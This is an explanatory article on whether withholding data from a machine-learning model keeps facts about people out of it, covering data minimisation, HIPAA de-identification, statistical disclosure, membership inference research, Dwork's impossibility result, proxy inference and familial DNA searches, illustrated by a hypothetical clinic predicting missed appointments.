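# Whether Restricting a Model's Inputs Prevents It from Learning About Protected Individuals

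## Ways of restricting what a model sees

Input restriction means withholding some data about people from a machine-learning model to keep facts about those people out of it. Privacy law is one reason to do it. The UK's data protection regulation limits organisations to the personal data they need for a given purpose, a rule called data minimisation. The ICO, which enforces the regulation, applies this rule to AI systems too. Protected persons are the people whose record, identity or particular attribute an organisation deliberately keeps from a model. Organisations that restrict inputs often make the stronger claim that the model therefore knows nothing about the protected persons. Whether that follows depends on what they withheld and on what "knows" means.

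A hypothetical clinic trains a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, so that staff can phone them the day before. Each row of the training data describes one patient's booking: name, phone number, age, postcode, department, hour, the pharmacy that fills the patient's prescriptions, the number of visits in the past year, HIV status, and whether the patient turned up. Data in which each row, document or image belongs to one person is called person-level input. HIV status is the sensitive attribute, the fact about a patient that should stay unknown. When the clinic tells its patients that the model "knows nothing about" their HIV status, it could be referring to any of five measures.

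### Five restrictions

The clinic might leave some people's records out. Suppose Ruth, a patient with HIV, objects to the project, and the staff delete her rows before training. The model doesn't depend on her records, but the clinic can still run it on her next booking, and the patterns it learned from other patients apply to her about as well as they apply to anyone.

Or the clinic might keep every row and delete the HIV column. Statisticians call withholding chosen values in this way suppression. The other columns, including department and pharmacy, stay, and the same people remain in the table. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that if everyone in the training data shares a condition, learning that a person is in the data reveals that they have it, even if the table never had a column for the condition. This would apply to a model trained only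 on bookings from an HIV department.

Deleting names, phone numbers and patient numbers removes the direct link between a row and a person but leaves the rest of the row unchanged. If the clinic does only this, HIV status is still a column in the training table and the model learns from it directly. The announcement is then true only in the sense that the model has no name to attach to the status. Someone may also still be able to work out who a row describes. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for European statistical offices, distinguishes formal identifiers, such as a population registration number, from quasi-identifiers, which are ordinary facts that may single a person out in combination. Ruth's age, postcode and department could together single her out. Coarsening, which means using less detailed data, such as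 ten-year age bands instead of ages, makes such combinations rarer.

A more drastic step is to replace the records with aggregates, so that the model receives only figures such as "of 240 patients in their thirties with a morning booking, 36 did not come". Statistical offices have the longest experience with tables like these. Hundepool and colleagues divide the methods of protecting them into those that give out less, by suppressing or merging figures, and those that add deliberate errors. Noise infusion, which alters the data or the results at random, is a method of the second kind. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the results, is one way to decide how much noise to add.

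Finally, the clinic might train on the full table, including the HIV column, but limit what the reception desk enters into the finished model to, for example, age and hour of booking. The model has learned whatever relation exists between HIV and attendance, and Ruth's row may have influenced what it learned, but for a new patient it receives only those two facts. The ICO's *data minimisation* checklist for auditors treats this stage separately, and suggests that organisations assess what they retain both when developing a model and when running it.

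All five differ from controlling who may query the model. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), a manual for US government agencies, distinguishes restricted data, where the agency cuts or alters the content, from restricted access, where it sets conditions on who sees the content and where. A clinic that locks its model in a back office restricts access to it, but the model may contain just as much information.

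### Training and use

Supervised models, which learn from past cases with known outcomes, take in data at two stages. Wired-Gov's *Data minimisation and privacy-preserving techniques in AI systems*, the text of an ICO article, gives the example of a bank. In training, the developers supply the age, income, occupation and location of previous customers, along with whether they repaid their loans. Later, the bank enters the same personal details for a new customer, and the model predicts whether that customer will default. Engineers call this second stage "inference", but statisticians use that word for drawing conclusions about the world or about a person, so "use" is clearer.

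Training sets the model's weights, the stored numbers that turn an input into a prediction. The weights mostly hold relations between columns, such as that people with early bookings miss more of them, or that people with many past visits miss fewer. Some simple kinds of model also keep part of their training data in raw form, as the ICO notes. The k-nearest-neighbours method, for example, predicts a new case by looking up the most similar old ones, so anyone who receives the model also receives some of the records. Other models keep only traces of their training data. A model is often unusually confident about people whose records it was trained on, so an outsider who sees its confidence scores can use them to work out whether someone was in the training data. The ICO gives the example of a model that predicts hospital discharge dates. An attacker who finds that a woman was in its training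 data doesn't see her file, but learns that she visited one of the hospitals that supplied the data during the period it covers. If those hospitals treated only HIV, this would reveal her diagnosis.

A different problem arises when the model is used, because deleting records cannot protect someone who had none in the training data. Suppose a man registers at the clinic a month after training ended. The clinic had no record of him during training, so none could have shaped the weights. When the receptionist enters his booking, the model combines his details with relations it learned from other patients, and its output may vary with his HIV status even though nobody ever entered it.

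So the clinic's sentence can mean that the weights contain no patient's HIV status, or that the model cannot infer the status of the patient it is being used on. The restrictions affect these differently. Leaving out a record, or replacing records with aggregates, affects only training. Deleting a column normally affects both training and use, because a model trained without a column cannot take it as input later. Shortening the receptionist's form affects only use.

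### Three kinds of disclosure

Official statisticians have worked for decades on how to publish detailed figures about a population without revealing facts about the people who supplied them, a problem closely related to the clinic's. They call a failure a disclosure, which Hundepool and colleagues define as someone learning from the released data something they did not already know about another person or organisation. The definition also applies to models if we read "the released data" as "the model and its outputs".

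Identity disclosure occurs when someone matches a record to a person. For example, the clinic gives its table, with names removed, to a software contractor, and an employee there who lives on Ruth's street recognises her from her age, postcode and department. The harm depends on what else is in the row. If nothing in it is confidential, the match reveals little more than that Ruth was in the table, although revealing that someone attended a clinic may be harmful in itself.

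Attribute disclosure means learning a confidential fact about a particular person, and it can happen without matching anyone to an individual record. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology reproduces a table of benefit recipients by county and monthly payment in which one county has two recipients, both in the column for $40 to $59. Anyone who knows that a person is a recipient in that county can therefore tell that person's payment to within $20. The Social Security Administration's rules forbid such a table because it lets a reader place a benefit within an interval of less than $50, and the remedy is to merge the county with a neighbour. Similarly, if the clinic published a count showing that all four patients from one village who attend on Tuesdays have HIV, anyone who knew that a person was one of the four would learn that person's HIV status.

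Inferential disclosure, the contested kind, occurs when released data let someone determine a characteristic of a person more accurately than would otherwise have been possible. In the committee's example, published data show that income closely tracks the purchase price of a home, and purchase prices are public, so a stranger can estimate a homeowner's income. The stranger does not have to match any records, and the homeowner need not have answered the survey. *RAPID* (2026), which proposes a measure of this risk for artificial data sets, stresses that the people affected may never have been in the original data, and that the inference may concern something they do not know themselves. For example, a table that describes only other people could let someone infer that a man has undiagnosed HIV.

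The idea of inferential disclosure goes back to the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius, who in 1977 counted any such gain in accuracy as a disclosure. Later definitions were less strict. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) reports that the version statisticians most often cite, by George Duncan and Diane Lambert, lets an outsider learn a "small" amount about an individual. Most statistical offices go further and disregard inferential disclosure, for two reasons given by Hundepool and colleagues. First, statistics exist so that people can infer relations between variables, and an office that treated every inference as a disclosure could publish nothing. Second, inferences predict how groups behave and are often poor guides to one person's values. The second reason holds only while the prediction is poor, so the US committee keeps an exception for unusually close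 associations, where someone could fit a regression model and generate predictions from it. Machine-learning models are built to generate predictions, so the exception matters more for the clinic than it did for publishers of printed tables.

### Representing and encoding

Disclosure concerns what people can learn, but a claim about what a model knows also concerns what happens inside the model. A neural network turns an input into a prediction through a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, which is the model's representation of the input at that step. When the receptionist enters Ruth's booking, the network turns her row into one such list after another, and the last layer gives the probability that she will not come.

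Researchers differ on when a list of numbers represents a fact, such as a patient having HIV. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes three senses of "represent". In the loosest sense, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a form that the rest of the system could use. The signal leaving the retina, for instance, contains the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process it much further before the identity is easy to read off. The strictest sense requires the information to actually affect what the system does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds a condition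 to the strictest sense, that it must be possible to make the model get the fact wrong. To test this, an experimenter would copy the relevant numbers from a run on a patient with HIV into a run on a patient without it, and see whether the model now handles the second patient as though he had the virus.

In the weak sense, a representation encodes an attribute if someone can predict the attribute from it better than chance. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to make that prediction from the model's internal numbers. If the pharmacy column alone predicts HIV status, then a representation that merely copies that column also encodes HIV status, even though the model has only copied its input. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter convention, under which a representation encodes an attribute only if a probe does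 better with it than with some simpler baseline.

A model's representations can contain leftover information that no later step uses, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. The survey considers it proper to use a probe to check whether a model encodes sensitive information, but not to claim that the model relies on it. The experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) support this for language models. Probes reliably recovered grammatical and other linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task.

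### Three questions and three views

The clinic's sentence therefore covers three questions. The first is whether HIV status is recoverable, meaning that someone with the permitted data, the model or its outputs could work out a patient's status. The second is whether the model represents it, meaning that its internal numbers encode the status and that the model inferred it rather than passing along an input that already revealed it. The third is whether the model uses it, meaning that Ruth's predicted chance of missing her appointment would change if the information about HIV were removed from the representation.

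A model can use only what its representations contain, and these can contain only what was in the input or the weights. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing cannot add information about a fact that the source lacked. If HIV status cannot be recovered from the input and weights together, the clinic's model can neither represent it nor use it. If it can be recovered, the model may or may not do either. Which question matters depends on the worry. A patient who fears that an employer will find out should care whether HIV status can be recovered, even if the model does not represent or use it. A patient who suspects that the clinic double-books the slots of people with HIV is asking whether the model uses it.

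There are three views on what restricting a model's inputs achieves. The first is that a model cannot reveal data it never received, so withholding the data is enough. The second is that a model can still infer withheld facts from proxies, which are permitted inputs correlated with the sensitive attribute. The third is that these inferences do occur but disclose nothing about the protected person, because they come from statistics about people in general, which would be the same without that person's record.

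## The view that a model cannot reveal what it never received

Privacy law and everyday practice mostly follow the first view, that withholding a fact keeps it out of a model. Article 5 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the EU law on which the UK based its own version, sets the data minimisation rule and makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply. The clinic would therefore need a reason for every column in its table. HIV status should stay out unless it helps to predict missed appointments. Nobody could then steal it from the project's files or extract it from what the model memorised of them.

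US health law applies a more mechanical version of this view. HIPAA, the law on how hospitals and insurers handle patient records, lets an organisation use and share data freely once it has de-identified them. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the text of the rule on eCFR, sets out one method, known as Safe Harbor, which requires removing 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs of patients and their relatives, employers and household members. The organisation must also reduce dates to the year, put everyone over 89 into a single age group, and reduce addresses to the state, or to the first three digits of the zip code if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares those digits.

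Removing the 18 identifiers does not satisfy Safe Harbor if the organisation has "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining data to identify a patient. HHS, the US health department, gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. A hospital that knows this is in the record has to remove it, although occupation is not one of the 18. The hospital would also fail the test if it knew that the researcher receiving the data would recognise a relative in it. Having read studies about re-identification doesn't count as actual knowledge, because Safe Harbor was meant to be simple. HHS accepts that the method leaves a very small risk of identification.

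Like any measure that only removes identifiers, Safe Harbor would leave diagnoses in the table, including the clinic's HIV column.

Lenders and employers often apply the same idea to race and sex by leaving both out of the models that score applicants. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. It guarantees that two applicants who differ only in race or sex get the same score.

### A ceiling on what a model can hold

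Information theory provides a proof that supports this view. Let S be the sensitive attribute, X the permitted input, and Z anything the model computes from X, such as a representation or a prediction. Uncertainty about S, written H(S), is measured in bits: a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a fact that is already known has none. The mutual information between S and X is the amount by which seeing X reduces that uncertainty on average:

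I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X)

Here H(S|X) is the uncertainty about S that remains once X is known. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if S and X are independent, meaning that an observer learns nothing about S from X.

The data-processing inequality states that if the model computes Z from X alone, then I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X). The proof starts from the information that X and Z together contain about S, which splits up in two ways:

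I(S;X,Z) = I(S;X) + I(S;Z|X)

I(S;X,Z) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z)

The term I(S;Z|X) is the information Z adds about S for someone who already has X. It is zero because the model computed Z from X, possibly with random noise unrelated to S. Setting the two lines equal gives I(S;X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(S;Z) cannot exceed I(S;X).

For example, let S be a fair coin toss and X a report of the result that is right 90% of the time. Before the report, the uncertainty about S is one bit. Afterwards it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so X carries about 0.53 bits of information on S. A model that receives only X can't hold more than that, however large it is, and nobody can use its output to guess the coin correctly more than 90% of the time. It may hold less. If the model flips the report at random one time in ten, its output matches the coin 82%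 of the time and carries only 0.32 bits.

Restricting inputs therefore limits what a model can hold about a person, and the limit is zero only if the permitted inputs are independent of the sensitive attribute. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to BERT, a language model from Google, and proved that its representation of a sentence contains no more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. If no two sentences have the same representation, which they consider a mild assumption, it contains exactly as much, so a network can reach the limit.

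The ceiling applies to an ideal observer who can extract all the available information, and real observers are much weaker. Pimentel and colleagues noted that how easily someone can extract a fact is a separate question. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure of information for observers with limited data to learn from, and proves that this measure does not obey the inequality. Processing can thus make a fact easier to extract, even though it cannot add information about that fact. A receptionist who sees Ruth's department and pharmacy may conclude nothing, but a model trained on thousands of records that include HIV status could use the same two facts to estimate the probability that she has HIV.

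The inequality also assumes that X is the model's only source of information about the person. The weights are a second source, so the model can reveal at most what X and the weights together contain about S. If the clinic deleted Ruth's rows before training, and the other patients' records are unrelated to hers, the weights add nothing about her beyond what X reveals. They also can't contain her record word for word. If the clinic gave Ruth a random ten-digit patient number, a model that never received it could produce it only by luck, with a chance of one in ten billion per attempt.

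One limitation is that the ceiling is an average over all patients. Suppose that 20 of the clinic's 1,000 patients have HIV, that five of those 20 use a pharmacy no other patient uses, and that the choice among the other pharmacies is unrelated to HIV status. The pharmacy column then carries only about 0.03 bits about HIV status, but it reveals those five patients' diagnoses outright.

### How hard it is to get records back out

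The inequality protects data that a model never received. Supporters of the first view also argue that outsiders can rarely recover even the data that it did receive, so that releasing a model is much less dangerous than releasing its training data. Josep Domingo-Ferrer, a co-author of the European handbook on disclosure control, makes this case in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*

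Domingo-Ferrer's main target is the membership inference attack, in which an outsider tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose Alice knows the age, job and postcode of her neighbour Neil, and an attack indicates that a record with those values was in the training set. If the set covers only part of the population, the record may belong to someone else with the same values, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the set covers everyone, Alice already knew that Neil was in it. Even then, she can be sure of his income only if everyone who shares his age, job and postcode earns about the same.

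This argument is weaker for people who stand out. If Alice knows that nobody else in the population shares Neil's details, a matching record is his even if the training set is a small sample. Domingo-Ferrer also asks whether Alice can be certain, which is a high standard because an employer or insurer might act on a strong suspicion.

Deleting a column prevents one kind of attack. To learn Ruth's HIV status from a model, an outsider could run a membership attack on two versions of her row, one marked HIV-positive and one marked HIV-negative, and see which the model appears to have been trained on. If the clinic deleted the HIV column before training, the two versions become identical, so the attack cannot distinguish them. The outsider could still try to infer her status from the other columns.

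Outsiders could try to rebuild entire records in the same way, by testing every possible combination of values. Domingo-Ferrer compares this to guessing a cryptographic key. A 64-bit record has about 18 quintillion possible versions, too many to test. A table with a few columns and a few values in each has far fewer, so an outsider might rebuild part of it. But the common combinations are the ones most worth guessing, and they reveal less than unusual ones. Without the original data, the outsider also has no sure way to tell a correct reconstruction from a plausible but wrong one.

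Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, checked 13 published attacks against four conditions:

- The model under attack is not badly overfitted, meaning that its accuracy on its training data is at most ten percentage points higher than on new data.
- Its accuracy is within 5% of the best known result, so that someone might actually deploy it.
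- When the attack flags a record as part of the training data, it is right at least 95% of the time, assuming that one record in ten really was.
- The attack is affordable, which rules out those that require the attacker to train several additional models.

The researchers looked at 61 combinations of an attack and a data set, and none met all four conditions. They could assess overfitting for 37 of these, and only seven of the 37 used a model that met the first two conditions. Sixteen of the 61 met the third.

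The assumption that one record in ten was in the training data makes a large difference, because researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members (records in the training data) and non-members. One early attack on models trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, caught 99% of members and wrongly flagged 3% of non-members. With equal numbers of each, 97% of the records it flags are members. If only 100 of 1,000 records are members, it flags 99 members and about 28 non-members, so 78% of the flagged records are members.

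*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tested LiRA, which many researchers consider the strongest attack of this kind. The attacker trains many imitation models, half of them with the target record and half without it, and checks which half's confidence on that record is closer to the real model's. On CIFAR-10, a similar photograph collection with fewer categories, an attacker with 256 imitation models identified 10.3% of the training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. Training the models with standard techniques against overfitting, as a company probably would, lowered the figure to 2.7%. Also starting from a model already trained on a larger image collection lowered it to 0.5%. The models' accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the first change and to 97.0% with both.

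All three of these studies come from the same group at a university in Catalonia. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *SoK*, a survey from the University of Cyprus, also argued that membership inference is harder than researchers had thought, but others have found the opposite. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, studied five defences with no mathematical guarantee and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by a factor of about ten. Those evaluations used weak attacks and didn't measure the risk to the most vulnerable records. The criticism about weak attacks doesn't apply to the LiRA experiments, but the risk to the most vulnerable records is a reason not to dismiss a figure like 0.5%, which would be 150 people in a training set of 30,000. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater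 than previously thought* describes a study in which attacks on diagnostic models extracted patient information more effectively than earlier research had suggested.

The results also depend on the kind of model. Jebreel and colleagues examined only models that sort inputs into categories, and left generative models to future work. For language models, Domingo-Ferrer cites research in which membership attacks barely beat guessing on the huge text collections used for initial training. In that research, the attacks worked far better on the data used for fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller and often more specialised collection. A clinic that fine-tuned a language model on its own letters to patients would face this higher risk.

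### What the view assumes about the remaining data

Even if every attack on training records failed, the permitted inputs could still reveal the sensitive attribute of the person they describe. The inequality limits this leakage to I(S;X), but the size of I(S;X) still has to be measured. The first view depends on assuming that it is close to zero.

The usual practices do not test this assumption. Data minimisation requires a column to be necessary for the purpose, but a necessary column may be closely related to the attribute that the organisation withheld. Safe Harbor addresses whether the data could identify someone. A lender can leave race out of a model without checking how well the applicant's address predicts it. Deleting the clinic's HIV column keeps HIV status out of the model only if department, pharmacy and number of visits together reveal almost nothing about it.

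## The view that withheld facts return through correlated data

The second view is that removing a column or a record seldom removes the fact, because other data still carry information about it. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Cynthia Dwork restated the statistician Tore Dalenius's strict 1977 standard as the goal that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this goal.

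Dalenius had not expected statistical offices to eliminate disclosures. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes his 1977 article as calling that goal "not operationally feasible". Dwork's result is stronger because it covers every method of altering data before release, including methods nobody has invented yet.

### Why no useful release can meet the goal

In Dwork's example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is a sensitive fact, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That alone reveals little, but once they look up the Lithuanian average, they know her exact height. This works even if Gross is not in the database, so deleting her record would not help her.

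The proof generalizes the example to a reader who wants to learn a secret and a helper who knows both the secret and the data. The release only has to be useful, meaning it answers questions whose answers the reader could not have predicted.

1. Write the answers that the release provides as a string of bits, w. Because the release is useful, w is hard to guess in advance.
2. Write the secret as a shorter string of bits, y.
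3. From w, the helper distils a string r, as long as y, that looks like a series of coin tosses to anyone who has not seen the release. The tool for this is a randomness extractor, a function that takes w and a random starting value s.
4. The helper gives the reader s and a scrambled version of the secret, y ⊕ r. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.
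5. Without the release, the reader cannot distinguish y ⊕ r from random bits and learns nothing from it.
6. With the release, the reader knows w, computes r from w and s, and undoes the scrambling, because (y ⊕ r) ⊕ r = y.

Suppose a clinic is about to publish the number of appointments that patients missed last year, and nobody outside can guess whether the number is odd or even. A helper tells Ruth's employer that she has HIV if and only if the number is odd. The employer learns nothing about her status until the clinic publishes the number, and then knows it for certain. This works even if the clinic removed Ruth's bookings before counting, as long as the helper knows which number the clinic will publish.

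Adding noise doesn't solve the problem. If the release is only approximately right, the helper and the reader may see slightly different versions of w, and an ordinary extractor would then give them different versions of r. Dwork's full proof uses a "fuzzy" extractor, which recovers the same r from any version of w that is close enough. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, worked out how much the reader gains. For a release that reveals all of w, the reader's chance of learning the secret exceeds the chance of someone who has only the helper's hint by at least

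1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^−ℓ)

Here γ is the chance that the data contain no secret of the required length, μ is the chance of finding the secret from the release without the hint, ε measures how far the extractor's output is from truly random, and ℓ is the length of the secret in bits. All four terms can be small, so the gain can be close to 1.

Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived", and it is, because a helper who knows that Ruth has HIV could simply tell the employer. The theorem rules out a privacy guarantee that holds regardless of what outsiders already know, but it does not show how often ordinary releases harm people.

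The Terry Gross example is closer to ordinary life, because it needs only a general fact and something that connects a person to it. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* gives a more realistic case, a neural network that researchers trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Anyone with the network and a photograph of a man could use it to guess his orientation, whether or not he took part in the study. Refusing to take part would hardly have protected him. One person's data make little difference to the trained network, so he would have had to persuade other people to refuse too.

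### How clues add up

Most inferences about people need no helper, only proxies. Suppose that 10% of people have some trait, and that a clue, such as a certain kind of purchase, appears in 60% of those who have the trait and 20% of those who do not. The clue is three times as common among people with the trait. Before anyone sees a clue, the odds that a given person has the trait are 1 to 9. Each clue multiplies the odds by three, so after k clues they are

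odds = (1/9) × 3^k

With three clues the odds are 27 to 9, which is a probability of 75%. With five they are 243 to 9, or about 96%. In a population of 10,000 people the numbers look like this:

| Clues present | People with the trait who show them all | People without it who show them all | Probability of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 600 | 1,800 | 25% |
| 2 | 360 | 360 | 50% |
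| 3 | 216 | 72 | 75% |
| 4 | 130 | 14 | 90% |
| 5 | 78 | 3 | 96% |

Each clue is weak on its own, and someone who inferred the trait from only one would be wrong three times out of four. This makes proxies hard to remove, because an organisation that checks its columns one at a time may find nothing alarming in any of them. If it deletes one of the five, a person who shows the other four still has a 90% probability of having the trait.

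A clue's absence is informative too. In this example, 40% of people with the trait lack any given clue, while 80% of people without the trait lack it, so each absent clue halves the odds of having the trait. A person who shows three of the five clues and lacks the other two has the trait with a probability of about 43%, compared with 75% if the other two had not been checked.

The calculation assumes that the clues are independent both among people with the trait and among people without it, but real clues often overlap. If every patient of the clinic's infectious-disease department used the pharmacy next door, and nobody else did, the pharmacy column would add nothing to the department column. A clue that only partly overlaps with another adds some information, but less than an independent clue would. Suppose that, among people who show the first clue, the second appears in 80% of those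 with the trait and 60% of those without. The second clue then multiplies the odds by 1.33 instead of 3, and the two clues together give a probability of 31% instead of 50%. A third clue that overlaps to the same degree raises the probability to 37%, whereas treating all three as independent would give 75%.

Clues can also reveal more together than the multiplication suggests. Suppose the infectious-disease department sees patients with HIV in the morning and gives travel vaccinations in the afternoon, while the other departments see everyone all day. The hour of a booking alone then reveals almost nothing about HIV, and the department alone leaves a lot of doubt, but the two together nearly determine whether the patient has it.

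To infer a trait from a clue, someone has to know how much more common the clue is among people with the trait, and they learn this from people whose status they already know. Even if the clinic deletes its own HIV column, the same relation still appears in medical studies, surveys and other hospitals' files. Ruth's privacy therefore depends partly on what other people have disclosed about themselves.

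### Relatives' DNA

DNA is an extreme case, because relatives inherit long identical stretches from shared ancestors. Two people who send samples to the same testing company can find out that they are cousins. The same comparison works for a person who never sent one, if someone else has a sample of their DNA.

In 2018 the FBI used a relative's DNA to find the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer in California. Investigators uploaded a DNA profile from a crime scene to GEDmatch, a public website where people look for relatives, and found a distant cousin. Five genealogists then spent four months tracing the family tree from the cousin to the killer. *Re-identification of genomic data using long range familial searches* (Erlich, Shor and colleagues, 2018) studied how often such a search would succeed. The study compared every pair among 600,000 people who had bought DNA tests and consented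 to research. It excluded pairs who were about as close as first cousins or closer, since close relatives often buy tests together and would have inflated the results. For 46% of people, the database still contained a match typical of a third cousin, who shares a pair of great-great-grandparents, or someone closer.

*Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018) used data from 1.28 million people and estimated that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. According to Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*, a database of about three million people would be enough to trace virtually any American of European descent, including those not in it. In general, a database covering only 2% of a population is estimated to contain a third cousin of nearly everyone in that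 population.

Erlich and colleagues estimated that a DNA match to a third cousin narrows the search for a person to about 850 of the cousin's relatives. Knowing where the person lives to within 100 miles reduces that to about 369, knowing their age to within ten years reduces it to 33, and knowing their sex leaves 16 or 17. With the exact year of birth instead of a ten-year range, one or two people remain. Safe Harbor allows a record to keep the year of birth, so a hospital could remove every name from a genetic data set and still leave enough information to identify someone. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* describes a 2018 demonstration in which researchers worked out the surname of an anonymous woman in a genetic study from relatives who had uploaded their own DNA to GEDmatch.

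The databases have grown a great deal since then. Tjader, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs*, report that by 2025 about 53 million people had allowed the five major testing companies to share their DNA data for finding relatives, and that investigators had publicly credited the technique with solving more than 1,600 cases. Not all of those databases are open to the police. GEDmatch, which police can search, held about two million profiles in 2025, according to *Past, Present and Future Perspectives of Forensic Genetics*.

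Tjader and colleagues also asked 1,123 US adults to choose between hypothetical versions of the programme. How police obtain DNA from the suspect's relatives accounted for 33% of the weight in their choices, compared with 1% for how much police could see about the testing company's customers. Respondents especially disliked secret collection, for instance from household rubbish, which most US jurisdictions allow without a warrant. Unlike the customers, the relatives had not agreed to share their data.

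### Iceland's non-participants

Relatives' DNA can also reveal medical facts. In Iceland, the company deCODE Genetics combined volunteers' DNA with genealogical records that cover almost the whole nation. *Sequence variants from whole genome sequencing a large group of Icelanders* (2015) reports that the company had read the entire genomes of 2,636 people and tested 101,584 more at selected positions, together nearly a third of a population of about 320,000. If a woman's parents, children and cousins are in the data, the company can estimate which stretches of DNA she carries without a sample from her.

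deCODE wanted to do this for some 280,000 Icelanders, living and dead, who had never agreed to take part, and to link the estimates to their hospital records. Iceland's data protection authority refused in 2013, as Kaiser (2013), in *Pioneering Icelandic Genetics Company Denied Approval for Data-Mining Plan*, reported. It objected that the people concerned had not consented. By then the company had already published several papers that used estimated DNA, according to Yandell, in *Nordic Gene Study Requires Consent*.

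deCODE could use the estimates to identify about 2,000 Icelanders with a mutation in the BRCA2 gene that sharply raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. ECOticias' *Genome study predicts DNA of the whole of Iceland* reports that the company was negotiating with the health authorities over whether to warn them. A warning could save lives, but some of these people had never taken a test and may not have wanted to know.

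The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, describes the compromise that deCODE accepted after the refusal. The company would estimate the DNA of people who had not consented, use the estimates briefly, and then delete them. Deletion protects people if someone tries to steal the estimates, but it does much less to protect them from deCODE itself, which could recreate the estimates from the volunteers' data and the family trees unless volunteers withdrew in large numbers.

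### Friends' posts

A person's friends can reveal information about them too, because people who talk to each other write about similar things. James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell (2019), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied the posts of Twitter users and their contacts. They measured how much a user's posts repeated the user's own earlier text and, separately, the contacts' earlier text. From this they calculated how accurately any method could, at best, predict the user's next words. The contacts' posts alone allowed 95% of the accuracy possible with the user's and contacts' posts combined. Posts from eight or nine contacts were enough to match the accuracy possible with the user's own past posts.

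Bagrow and colleagues concluded that someone could in principle profile a person who had never joined the platform, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. Everyone whose predictability they measured had an account, and friends may write differently to someone who isn't on the platform. The 95% is also a share of a theoretical maximum, like the limit set by the data-processing inequality, and a real method might fall well short of it. The next word of a post is usually not a sensitive fact, although language models can infer facts such as a person's home town or income from ordinary text.

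### Weak links and wrong guesses

Critics of the second view reply that most correlations are much weaker than these examples. If each clue were only 1.2 times as common among people with the trait, five independent clues would raise the probability from 10% to about 22%. Rare traits are also harder to infer. At the clinic, where 2% of patients have HIV, three of the stronger clues would raise the probability to about 36%, and five to about 83%.

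A model can also be right about a group without being right about each member. In the table above, a prediction based on five clues is right 96% of the time, but only 81 people out of 10,000 show all five. Another 922 people have the trait but do not show all five, and the evidence about many of them is weak. This is a fair objection to the claim that models can work out anything about anyone. The objection is less useful to an organisation that has promised to protect everyone, because the prediction still correctly exposes 78 people.

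Accuracy figures can also overstate how much correlated data reveals, because they often include what anyone could have guessed without it. If 10% of people have a trait, a person who always guesses "no" is right 90% of the time. In *My sister's keeper?*, Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) predicted people's DNA from a sibling's. They were right 91.9% of the time at positions where the tested sibling had two copies of the common version and the rarer version made up at most 20% of copies in the population. If the rarer version makes up exactly 20%, a guess that a stranger has two common copies is right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The same guess about the sibling of someone with two common copies is right 81% of the time, if the parents are unrelated. Knowing the sibling's DNA therefore adds 17 percentage points, and it adds less where the rarer version is even less common.

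*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), a study of search-engine data released under EU competition rules, counts an inference as a disclosure only if it goes beyond a suitable baseline of prior information. The Icelandic estimates would still count on this approach, because knowing that a particular woman's mother and sister carry a BRCA2 mutation reveals far more about her than the national rate does.

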